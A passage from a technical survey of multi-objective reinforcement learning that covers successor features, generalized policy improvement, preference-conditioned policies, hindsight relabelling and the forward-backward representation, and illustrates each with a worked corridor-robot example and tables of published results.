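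The bound is no more informative when GPI fails completely. Suppose the corridor has a third item, C, two steps up a side branch from cell 0, and neither stored policy ever enters the branch. The features now count As, Bs and Cs, and the operator sets w to (0, 0, 1). From cell 0, the predicted total of C is 0 for every move under both policies, so the robot has no reason to go up. If it breaks ties at random, it might enter the branch. From the cell next to C, it would then take the item, because ψ includes the features of the first step, whichever action that is. The trained weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each at a distance of √2 from the new ones, so the bound on the robot's loss is 20 × √2 ≈ 28.3. This bound is useless to the operator because the robot could earn at most 0.9.

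Both theorems also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound with a term for changed dynamics.

### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on two problems. The first was the navigation problem with 250 successive tasks, in which an agent started in one of four rooms and tried to reach a goal in the farthest. On the way it could pick up twelve objects of three classes. Each task lasted 20,000 steps and gave every class a new random reward between −1 and 1. The agent estimated the new weights from the rewards it observed. It used GPI over its stored policies while it learned successor features for a new policy, then stored that policy too.

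The comparison methods were Q-learning, which learned every task from scratch, and a policy-reuse method, which sometimes followed an old policy while learning a new one. The successor-feature agents achieved more than twice the average return of policy reuse, which in turn achieved about twice that of Q-learning. This is strong evidence that stored policies help across a long series of objectives, but weaker evidence for instant switching, because the agents kept learning throughout each task. They also received a signal whenever the task changed and could store an unlimited number of policies.

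The robot-arm experiment, which trained the agent on four of twelve targets, is closer to a test of switching. The agent stored one set of successor features for each training target and updated all four sets with every movement of the arm. Its performance on the training targets soon came close to the best achievable. While learning to reach one target, it also got better at reaching the others, including the eight for which it had no dedicated policy.

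Each task's weight vector had a 1 for its own target and a 0 for the other eleven, so every test task was √2 away from every training task, the same distance as C is from A and B. GPI still worked for the arm because the distance to a test target changes whenever the arm moves, so the stored policies collect different totals of that feature and the agent can compare them. GPI fails for C in the corridor because the predicted totals for C are all zero.

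### One policy per feature

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, found that storing one policy for each feature fails when some of the new weights are negative. Each of these policies is trained with a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the others, an approach several early studies used. Alver and Precup's agent collected red and green items on a 10 × 10 grid. A policy trained with a weight of 1 on red and 0 on green incurs no penalty for collecting green items, so it walks over any in its way. If the operator later makes green items harmful, the agent has no stored policy that collects red items while avoiding green ones.

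They fix this by training each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. The corridor robot's policies 1 and 2 are examples, because walking to A and stopping is optimal for (1, −1), and walking to B and stopping is optimal for (−1, 1). On the grid, two such policies were enough for good performance on all 17 test weightings, which covered every combination of signs except two negative weights. Adding up to three more made no difference.

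Alver and Precup prove that, with n features, n policies are enough to collect the highest possible total reward under any weights. The proof requires that transitions are deterministic and that the agent can collect each type of feature without touching the others. It also requires that performance is measured by undiscounted total reward, so the speed and order of collection do not matter. For example, with A worth 1 and B worth 3, a robot earns an undiscounted total of 4 whichever item it fetches first. GPI with policies 1 and 2 is optimal without discounting, but with discounting it earns 3.187 instead of 3.356.

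The difference can be large. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) tested these independent policies in a four-room environment with discounted returns and found that the policies performed poorly. The researchers suggest that this is because the method's guarantee omits discounting.

### Finding a complete set

If the stored policies include a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every linear weighting, GPI is also optimal for every linear weighting, because by Theorem 1 it is never worse than the best stored policy. Alegre and colleagues point out that a policy's successor features, averaged over starting states, equal its vector of expected returns in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field had already developed algorithms for finding convex coverage sets, and Alegre and colleagues adapted one,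 optimistic linear support, to successor features.

The algorithm considers non-negative weights w that add up to 1. The return of each stored policy is a linear function of w. With two features, its graph is a straight line, and the graph of the best stored return is a chain of straight segments. Two stored policies tie at each corner where segments meet. The optimal return is a convex function of w, so its graph never bends downwards, and its gap above any one segment is largest at one of the segment's ends. The algorithm therefore only has to look for missing policies at the corners and at the extreme weightings.

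It proceeds as follows:

1. Put the extreme weightings, in which one feature has a weight of 1 and the rest 0, in a queue with top priority.
2. Take the weighting with the highest priority from the queue, train a policy for it and calculate the policy's successor features from the start.
3. If these successor features are new, store the policy, find the new corners and add them to the queue. Delete any queued weighting at which the new policy beats the previous best.
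4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The priority of a corner is an optimistic estimate of how much a new policy could gain there. A small linear program calculates the highest return at the corner that is consistent with the optimal returns for the weightings already solved. The priority is this figure minus the best return any stored policy achieves there.

In the corridor, suppose that the robot learns to stop after fetching the only item that counts when the other has a weight of 0. The algorithm then makes five training runs:

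| Weights on A and B | Best stored return | Policy found | Its totals of A and B | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | A, then stay | (1, 0) | 1.000 |
| (0, 1) | 0.000 | B, then stay | (0, 0.9) | 0.900 |
| (0.474, 0.526) | 0.474 | A, then B | (1, 0.729) | 0.857 |
| (0.146, 0.854) | 0.769 | B, then A | (0.656, 0.9) | 0.864 |
| (0.332, 0.668) | 0.819 | nothing better | | 0.819 |

After the fifth run, the queue is empty. The two policies that fetch both items form a convex coverage set, so the first two policies are no longer needed for non-negative weights.

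An agent can often stop training new policies early, because GPI handles some of the weightings that have no stored policy of their own. In one experiment by Alegre and colleagues, a submarine had to trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After training just three policies, GPI reproduced the outcomes of the whole convex coverage set. On a four-target version of the robot-arm problem, the algorithm succeeded after five policies, while the competing methods still had not solved it after three times as many. Alegre and colleagues also prove that if every weighting has a stored policy within ε of optimal, GPI is also within ε of optimal.

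The guarantee has two limits that matter to an operator. First, it covers only non-negative weights. This restriction loses generality, contrary to what Alegre and colleagues say. They argue that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but no positive constant makes the weights (1, −1) non-negative. A designer who expects both signs can include each feature and its negation, which doubles the number of features. Second, the guarantee of optimality holds only from the states in which the agent starts. If the operator changes the weights partway through a trip, the robot may be in a state for which the set has no optimal policy. Theorem 1 still applies there, so the robot does at least as well as any stored policy would from that point.

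### Changing the weights from state to state

According to Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, the number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. They try to get the same behaviour from fewer stored policies by using the option keyboard, a method from 2019. In ordinary GPI, the agent uses the operator's weights in every state. With the option keyboard, a second learned policy, called a meta-policy, chooses GPI's weights in each state. The name comes from a comparison with music, in which the stored policies are keys and a choice of weights is a chord.

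The corridor robot can use this to correct its mistake at w = (1, 3). The meta-policy gives GPI the weights (0, 1) until the robot has B, and (1, 0) after that. The robot walks to B as policy 2 does, then to A as policy 1 does. This earns 3.356, the most possible, even though none of its stored policies fetches both items.

The 2025 method builds the set of stored policies step by step. It trains the meta-policy with the policies it has so far, then checks the corner weightings for objectives that no choice of weights in each state can solve. If it finds one, it trains a new policy for that objective and repeats. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues prove that the finished set allows optimal behaviour for every linear weighting with no more policies than a convex coverage set. They report that the method outperformed earlier GPI methods, by a larger margin when there were more features. The designer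 still has to train the meta-policy on many weightings in advance. Alegre and colleagues argue that this is easier than training more ordinary policies, since the meta-policy can often repeat the same weights for many steps.

A meta-policy can also pursue some objectives that are not weighted sums of the features. Alver and Precup trained a meta-policy to collect all the items of one type before any of the other. Using their stored set of independent policies, it learned faster than with one policy per feature and eventually did as well as an agent trained directly on the task. But it still had to learn the objective by trial and error, so the agent could not switch to it immediately.

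### When several agents choose separately

Theorem 1 depends on a single agent choosing the actions in an environment that otherwise stays the same. Teams often break both conditions. Suppose each robot in a warehouse has its own stored policies and applies GPI independently. It learned its successor features while its teammates followed certain policies, so those features may be wrong if the teammates also switch policies.

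In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) construct an example in which two agents each choose action 0 or 1, twice. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and the current state. The state in which they make their second choice depends on whether their first actions match. In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 starts with 0 and agent 2 starts with 1. They earn 134 and 153, for a total of 287.

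Now both agents apply GPI separately under the same weights. Agent 2 predicts that it could earn 175 by starting with action 0, so it switches. Agent 1 still predicts a return of 134, so it keeps its action. But their first actions now match, which takes them to a different state, and agent 1 earns only 93. The team's total is 268, which is 19 less than if both had followed the better stored policy. This is still more than the 213 earned by the other stored policy, so the example doesn't demonstrate the claim in the paper's abstract that separate choices can do worse than every stored policy. A central controller that applied GPI to both agents' actions together would earn 321, the most possible.

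Zhao and Li blame the failure on agent 1's outdated prediction. Agent 2's scoring also contributes, because it counts only agent 2's own return. Switching raises that return by 22 but lowers its teammate's by 41. If each agent scored its actions by the team's total return, agent 1 would switch, agent 2 would not, and the team would earn 321 from the same stored policies. Separate choices could still be unsafe, however. Two robots might each predict that going through an empty doorway would help the team, and then collide in it.

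A central controller is practical only for small teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. A simpler rule is for the whole team to follow whichever stored joint policy has the highest value in each state. Zhao and Li prove that this rule is always safe if the predictions are accurate. Every agent's teammates behave as they did in training, so the predictions stay valid. However, the team can only follow joint policies it has already stored, which is a problem if the operator wants to give each robot a different objective.

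Separate choices can work well if the agents do not affect each other. Zhao and Li tested this with two agents that collected resources on a 5 × 5 grid. When both tried to enter the same cell, they collided with a probability that the researchers varied. The table shows the team's average return when the agents had to work in the same area, including results for a learned coordinator that chose a stored policy for each agent:

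| Collision probability | Whole team switches together | Each agent chooses separately | Learned coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 |

The fall from 38.8 to 7.1 may be due to outdated predictions, but it may also be due to the features leaving out collisions. Each collision took 2 points off an agent's reward, and even a perfectly up-to-date prediction of the features would have missed that penalty. The coordinator trained on rewards that included it.

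## Training one policy that takes the preference as an input

An agent that switches objectives by choosing among stored policies may need many of them when there are many features. The agent also learns some things repeatedly, because similar preferences often call for nearly the same behaviour. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the preference weights w as an input, so what it learns under one preference can help with others.

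This works under three assumptions. The operator's weights must lie in the range sampled during training. The network must have enough capacity for all the behaviours those weights require. Nearby weights must require similar behaviour, because the agent trains on a finite sample of weights and the network has to generalise to the rest.

### The training loop

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe the usual way to train such a policy with linear weights. In outline, the agent repeats these steps:

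1. Draw weights w at random at the start of an episode.
2. Act with the policy π(a | s, w) until the episode ends.
3. After each step, record the state, the action, the next state and the vector of reward features φ.
4. Update a critic, which is a network that predicts the discounted total of each feature, and use its predictions to make actions with a high weighted total more likely. The critic and the policy both receive w.

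The critic predicts unweighted totals. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) points out that these totals still depend on w, because the policy behaves differently under different weights. A fully trained corridor robot collects (1, 0.729) when A and B are both worth 1, and (0.656, 0.9) when B is worth 3. A critic without w could only predict an average of the two.

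Recording φ instead of the weighted reward also lets the agent reuse its experience. A robot that enters B's cell records (0, 1), whatever B was worth in that episode, and can later compute the reward it would have received if B had been worth a different amount. Only off-policy methods can reuse these steps, because they can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

### The envelope update

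The value-based version needs only a critic, which predicts a vector Q(s, a, w). The agent takes the action with the highest w·Q(s, a, w). Abels and colleagues trained a single network this way, using an update much like ordinary Q-learning. The target is φ + γQ(s′, a′, w), where a′ is the action that maximizes w·Q(s′, a′, w).

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, widened the search for the best next action. Their envelope update also considers the network's predictions for every other preference w′, but scores all of them with the current w:

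y = φ + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where (a*, w*) = argmax over a and w′ of w·Q(s′, a, w′)

Suppose the corridor network has learned correct totals for the preferences (1, 0) and (0, 1), but still predicts zero for everything under (1, 3). The robot steps right from cell 0 to cell 1 and collects nothing. Under the narrower update, the target for this step is (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0), so the network learns nothing about (1, 3). The envelope update instead uses a prediction made under (1, 0). It gives totals of (0.729, 1) for taking B from cell 1 and then following the preference for A alone, which are worth 3.729 under (1, 3). The target is therefore 0.9 × (0.729, 1) = (0.656, 0.9), the correct totals for fetching B and then A.

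The maximum over w′, like the maximum over stored policies in GPI, evaluates behaviour learned for other objectives under the current one and takes the best. GPI does this when the agent acts and leaves the stored values unchanged, which is why the robot with two stored policies went left at (1, 3) and earned 3.187 instead of 3.356. The envelope update does it during training and saves the result in the network, so later updates can build on it.

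Computing the maximum over all preferences is infeasible, so the algorithm samples a batch of preferences and a batch of stored steps, pairs every preference with every step, and takes the maximum over the batch. At first, the loss measures the distance between the predicted and target vectors. It gradually shifts towards the difference between their preference-weighted values, because a loss based on the vectors alone is hard to optimize when there are many distinct best outcomes.

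Yang and colleagues prove that repeated envelope updates converge to the best achievable value for every w, provided that the agent updates every state, action and preference exactly. One of their theorems, that each update brings any two value functions closer together, is too strong as stated. Their distance measure compares the two functions' predictions for each w only when scored with that same w, but the update also uses predictions for w′ scored with w. Two functions can therefore be at distance zero and still produce different targets. The convergence result still holds, because after one complete round of exact updates the prediction for w is already the best one available when scored with w, so the maximum over w′ no longer makes a difference. The benefit of taking that maximum must therefore come from incomplete learning, which is normal for a neural network.

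The experiments support this. In one test, an agent walked down a binary tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients and each the best choice for some weighting. The envelope update scored 0.987 out of 1 for how completely the agent recovered the best outcomes, and the narrower update scored 0.914. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the average weighted return was 321 with the envelope update and 163 with the narrower one, although results varied widely between runs. The two methods scored almost the same on a simpler treasure-hunting problem with ten treasures.

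### Universal successor features

When the reward vector consists of the reward features, Q(s, a, w′) is the same thing as the successor features of the policy for w′. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, had already combined the two families in this way. They noticed that w does two jobs in a preference-conditioned value function, since it specifies both the reward and the policy to evaluate. They separated the two by giving the policy its own label z, which is the weight vector for which that policy is optimal:

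Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

One network learns ψ for all z. To act under new weights w, the agent chooses a set C of labels and applies GPI to the corresponding policies:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ max_{z∈C} ψ(s, a, z)·w

If C contains only w, this is an ordinary preference-conditioned agent. If C contains the training weights, this is the method with stored policies. C can also contain both, or any other weights. For example, *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on multi-agent learning, describes drawing C from tasks similar to w.

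If C contains only the training weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the corridor robot repeats its mistake at (1, 3), however accurate its predictions are. It can earn 3.356 with C = {(1, 3)}, but only if the network generalizes correctly to those weights, which it may never have trained on. Borsa and colleagues adapt the bound on GPI's loss to this case by replacing the stored policies' weights with the labels in C. Adding w to C removes the bound's distance term but may add a large prediction error.

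Such an error can be serious even if C also contains reliable policies, because GPI picks the highest prediction. Suppose C contains all three labels and the network overestimates the total of B by 0.15 for staying in cell 0 under the label (1, 3). Staying there for one step and then fetching both items is worth 3.02, but the network predicts 3.47, more than for any other option. The robot stays, and because its state hasn't changed, it makes the same choice at every step and never collects anything.

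Universal successor features are still in use. Nikulski and colleagues built on them in 2026.

### Updating the policy directly

A robot that controls its joints with continuous forces can't easily search for the action with the highest value, so designers often train a separate policy network by policy gradient. This method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average. The comparison with the average is called the advantage, and with several objectives it is a vector with one number per feature:

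Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's own actions. The update increases

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w) × (Adv(sₜ, aₜ)·w)

Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to go left or right from cell 0, and then always fetches both items. Going left yields totals of (1, 0.729), and the average over both directions is (0.828, 0.8145), so the advantage of going left is (0.172, −0.086). With weights (1, 1), the weighted advantage is +0.086, and the update makes going left more likely. With (1, 3), it is −0.085, and the update makes going left less likely. Because the network receives w as an input, it can learn to go left under the first weights and right under the second.

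Most of the systems below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Disney's AMOR robot controller also takes reward weights as an input.

### Interference between objectives

In the last example, a gain of 0.172 on A partly cancelled a loss of 0.086 on B. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that such cancellation badly weakens training. In their tests on simulated robots, the gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Summing the weighted advantages before the update removed up to 65 percent of their total size.

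When B is worth about 2.01, the two numbers in the corridor cancel completely, as they should, because going left and going right are then equally good. So the second figure does not prove that training lost anything useful. The proposed remedy's effect on performance is a better reason to consider it.

The remedy, called D3PO, changes the order of operations in PPO. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio has moved more than a set limit, often 20 percent, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training loss. Earlier methods add up the weighted advantages and then apply this limit once. D3PO applies the limit to each objective separately and then adds up the results.

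The order only matters once the limit applies. Suppose an update has already raised the probability of going left by 30 percent under the weights (1, 1). If the robot adds the advantages first, the total is positive, so the limit stops the update from raising the probability further. Under D3PO, the limit stops the push from A, but B still pushes the probability back down. This makes D3PO more conservative about changes on which the objectives conflict. Ambadkar and colleagues emphasize a somewhat different benefit, which is that D3PO preserves the learning signal.

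### Policies that stop responding to the weights

Training may also produce a policy that behaves the same whatever w is, because using w can increase the return very little. If A is worth 1 and training draws the worth of B uniformly between 0 and 3, a corridor robot that always fetches A and then B averages a return of 2.094. A robot that responds perfectly to w averages 2.121, which is 1.3 percent more. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that agents can score well on the standard measures while ignoring the preference.

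D3PO adds a term to the loss that penalizes this. For each sampled w, the algorithm creates a slightly different w′ and compares the probabilities that the policy gives to actions under each:

(KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is zero when this difference is proportional to the distance between the preferences. This is a crude description of good behaviour. The corridor robot should do exactly the same thing whether B is worth 0.5 or 1.5, but the penalty pushes it to behave differently at those two values. The penalty also does not distinguish useful differences from useless ones, so the rest of the loss has to do that.

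Ambadkar and colleagues removed each change in turn and trained for 1.5 million steps on three simulated robots with two objectives each. The table gives the hypervolume of each policy's outcomes, in units of 100,000:

| Robot | Full D3PO | Advantages added first | No diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.76 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.86 |

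On the humanoid, removing either change left a policy with a single outcome for all preferences. Both changes matter little on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the main comparison, with 5 million steps, D3PO's average weighted return on the humanoid was 556, against 367 for the next best method. On a building-control task with nine objectives, it led by only 3,500 to 3,440. Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, and they say that two of the competing methods had originally used six to eight times as many steps as their papers stated. The results therefore show how the methods compare when steps are limited.

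### Where to combine the objectives

A designer can multiply by w at several points. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared three of them on walking humanoids. In the reward-level version, the agent computes one weighted reward at each step, and the critic predicts a single number. In the advantage-level version, the agent learns a separate prediction for each objective and adds up the weighted advantages. The loss-level version applies PPO's limit to each objective before multiplying by w, as D3PO does, but omits D3PO's diversity term.

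The humanoid had to follow a set direction and speed, and the reward for doing so was fixed. The weights covered five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. To test each aspect, the researchers raised its weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while the other four shared the remainder. In the table, "response" is the average rate at which an aspect's score rose with its own weight, and "leakage" is the average rate at which the other scores changed. ProtoMotions and MimicKit are two independent software frameworks for training humanoids.

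| | Hypervolume | Response | Leakage | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

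In ProtoMotions, combining the objectives at the reward gave about twice the response and nearly three times the hypervolume. In MimicKit, it gave the lowest hypervolume of the three. Only leakage followed the same pattern in both, and it was higher when the agent combined the objectives early. Some of this leakage is intended because the weights add up to 1. Raising one weight lowers the others, so a policy that follows its weights closely should let the other styles decline.

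Huang and colleagues suggest that late combination gives cleaner control because the objectives stay separate for longer. This can't be the whole explanation, because an advantage is linear in the rewards, so with perfect critics the reward-level and advantage-level updates would be identical. The differences must come from how well the networks learned and from details such as how each framework scales its rewards. Each version had only three training runs per framework.

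The smoothness weight had almost no effect in the advantage-level version in ProtoMotions, though the averages don't show this. Its response was 0.009, and when the researchers compared pairs of settings, the higher weight produced the smoother walk only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance.

In ProtoMotions, Huang and colleagues also tried PCGrad, which removes the part of each objective's gradient that opposes another's. It performed about the same as the advantage-level and loss-level versions. If interference had been the main obstacle there, PCGrad or the separate limits should have helped. The large gains from D3PO may therefore not carry over to other systems.

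*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the objectives even later. Its algorithm, DiME, computes a separate improved policy for each objective and then trains one policy to imitate them all, using the weights to set how closely it imitates each. Under certain conditions, this makes the weights independent of the objectives' scales, so switching an energy feature from moves to joules has no effect. But the weights then can't express a fixed trade-off, such as one B being worth three As, because tripling the value of every B would also have no effect.

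### Which weights to train on

The range of weights used in training limits what the operator can later ask for. If A is always worth 1 in training and B is never worth more than 2, fetching A first is best in every episode. If an operator later sets B to 3, the network has not been trained on any preference for which the robot should turn right. Many benchmarks use non-negative weights that add up to 1, so they never train an agent to avoid anything the features count positively.

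Within the range, some weights may come up too rarely for the policy to learn from them. With five styles and uniform sampling, one style has more than 90 percent of the weight in only about one episode in 2,000. Huang and colleagues sampled from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5, which favours unequal weights and raises this to about one episode in 50. This mattered because they tested weights up to 0.95.

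Other algorithms concentrate on particular regions of the preference weights. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bonin, Strickland and Durand worked with two such algorithms. CAPQL draws weights from a cone around equal weighting, and GPI-PD draws them from a set that it also uses for GPI.

### How relabelling can narrow the preferences

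Off-policy agents can also change the weights after an episode. Yang and colleagues pair each stored step with newly drawn weights, which is harmless because φ does not depend on w. Bonin and colleagues studied a riskier practice that comes from hindsight experience replay, a technique for agents that have to reach goals. If such an agent ends up somewhere other than its goal, the technique changes the record as though that place had been the goal, so the record becomes a valid example of how to get there.

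The equivalent for preferences is to replace the requested weights with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. Suppose a simulated hopper has to balance speed against energy use, but it only shuffles forwards a short way before falling over within a few dozen steps. We can learn little from this about the requested trade-off, yet relabelling trains the critic as if the shuffle were the preferred result. After many early falls, the critic has trained on a narrow cluster of preferences and neglected the rest.

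Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms in nine environments. Relabelling reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and improved it in one. In the 19 that got worse, the policy's weighted return was more than 10 percent below the unmodified agent's for an average of 69 percent of preferences. Two robots whose episodes never end early were among the worst affected, so early falls are not the only cause.

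The training error does not reveal the problem either. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the critic's error was smaller for relabelled steps than for the original ones, because the critic fitted the narrow cluster well. A designer therefore has to test the policy across the whole range of weights.

The harm depends on how much of the original range remains. For one algorithm on the two-objective hopper, relabelling half of the steps had no measurable effect, and relabelling three-quarters cost about half a standard deviation. Relabelling every step cost 3.5. This suggested a simple repair, which is to mix the two sets of weights:

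w_used = 0.75 × w_requested + 0.25 × w_achieved

If the operator requested (0.5, 0.5) and the agent achieved (1, 0), the agent trains with (0.625, 0.375). The same mixture restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the share of neglected preferences from 69 to 6 percent. It made one previously unaffected combination worse. The tests covered only two or three objectives.

Part of the harm in earlier versions came from a separate mistake in the standard formula, which sets negative totals to zero before computing the achieved weights. Energy use counts as a negative reward, so its weight always became zero and the agent learned to ignore it. Correcting the formula removed all of the harm on one of the ant tasks, but the harm on the hopper remained.

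### One network or several

Sharing a network saves memory and computation. In *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues replaced a system that had a separate policy and critic for each objective with one preference-conditioned pair. The shared pair did as well or better on all six robot-walking tasks. It could also train towards a chosen balance of objectives, whereas each separate policy and critic could only improve its own objective. Ambadkar and colleagues report that D3PO outperformed collections of up to 200 networks while using up to 99 percent fewer parameters.

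The shared network may still be too small, or trained too briefly, to represent everything it has to. On the fruit tree, Yang and colleagues' agent was close to optimal when the tree had 32 best outcomes, but with 128 it found a smaller share of them and made larger errors. The training length was the same, so the agent also had less experience per fruit on the larger tree. A designer can check for this by training specialists for a few weightings. If the specialists do much better than the shared policy at their own weights, the shared policy needs more capacity or training.

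### Filling in between preferences

Borsa and colleagues note that using a neural network amounts to assuming that values change smoothly with w. This is reasonable for the value of the best plan, which changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. But the best plan can change abruptly. In the corridor, the robot's totals jump from (1, 0.729) to (0.656, 0.9) as the worth of B passes 2.01. A network that smooths over this jump may choose the wrong plan near the boundary, but the two plans are worth nearly the same there, so the robot loses little value.

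Smoothing can do much more harm when actions are continuous. Suppose a delivery robot should pass an obstacle on the left under one preference and on the right under another. If the network outputs a single steering angle and blends the left and right angles at intermediate weights, the robot drives straight into the obstacle. A policy that outputs probabilities over angles can avoid this if it can put high probability on angles to either side and little on those in the middle.

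CAPQL makes the assumption more accurate by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the best outcome shifts continuously with the weights instead of jumping. The robot then optimizes a slightly different objective from the one the operator specified, and a large bonus can make it act randomly even when one action is clearly better.

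## Preparing for rewards that are unknown during training

A preference-conditioned policy responds only to weights on features that the designer listed before training, such as the As and Bs in the corridor. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to remove this limit. The agent first trains without any reward, learning only how its actions lead from state to state. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent must produce a good policy with a small calculation and no further learning or planning.

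Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that preparing for unknown rewards is easy if computation is unlimited. The designer could list every possible reward function up to some precision and train a policy for each. But with only four cells and eleven possible rewards per cell, the list has 11⁴ = 14,641 entries. A practical method has to exploit what the policies have in common. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c has already learned most of what it needs to get from a to c.

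### Discounted visits to each state

Dayan's successor representation stores the discounted number of visits to each state. In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the count has to cover regions instead. The successor measure of a policy π is the discounted number of visits to a region X that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s:

M^π(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ ∈ X | s, a, π)

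If there are finitely many states, X can be a single state s′, and the value of π under any reward r(s′) follows as it does with Dayan's representation:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all s′

Suppose the corridor contains no items, so the robot's cell is its whole state, and a policy walks to cell 2 and stays there. If the robot goes right from cell 0, its first step ends in cell 1 and every later step ends in cell 2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1 for cell 1 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for cell 2. If the reward is 1 for each step that ends in cell 2 and −0.5 for each step that ends in cell 1, the policy's value from cell 0 is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5.

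To find the best policy for a reward, the agent needs the successor measures of many policies. A table of these measures would have an entry for every combination of state, action, destination and policy.

### The forward-backward representation

The forward-backward representation (FB), which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, compresses this table into two learned functions. The forward function F(s, a, z) depends on the agent's state, its action and its policy. The backward function B(s′) depends only on the destination. Each outputs d numbers, and their dot product approximates the number of visits:

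M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the stored training data that lies in state s′. The task vector z, also d numbers long, identifies the policy π_z, which takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. To see why this is a sensible policy, substitute the approximation into the formula for Q:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′)
= F(s, a, z)·[Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)]

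The bracket is the average of B(s′)r(s′) over the stored data. If the agent uses this average as its task vector z, the value of each action under π_z is F(s, a, z)·z. The policy π_z already takes the action with the highest such value in every state, so policy improvement would leave it unchanged, which means it is optimal. To switch to a new reward, the agent therefore averages B(s)r(s) over a sample of stored states.

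The empty corridor shows this exactly. Let B mark each cell separately, with a 1 in that cell's own position and 0 elsewhere. Then F has to equal the number of visits divided by ρ. The table shows the calculation for going right from cell 0:

| | Cell −1 | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stored data, ρ | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Discounted visits, M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
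| F = M/ρ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| Reward, r | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| z = ρ × r | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.1 |

So F·z = 4 × (−0.125) + 90 × 0.1 = 8.5, which is the true value. The shares in ρ cancel because F divides by them and z multiplies by them. Staying in cell 0 for one step first is worth 7.65 and going left first is worth 6.885, both less than 8.5, so π_z goes right.

An agent can learn F and B from experience because the successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation. The visits that follow an action consist of one visit to the next state plus γ times the visits that follow from there. This leads to a loss with two terms:

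L = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

In the first term, s⁺ is a random stored state, and the bars mark copies of the networks that the update holds fixed. This term moves the prediction at one step toward the discounted prediction at the next. The second term raises the prediction for the state that came next. Neither term contains a reward, and training draws z at random.

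Touati and colleagues show that F contains the successor features for a set of features computed from B. FB is therefore a version of universal successor features that learns its own reward features. It also avoids the collapse into constant features that Chua and colleagues found. If B were constant, FB would predict that the agent's future visits match the stored data no matter what the agent does, and the loss penalizes that error.

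### What a small number of dimensions discards

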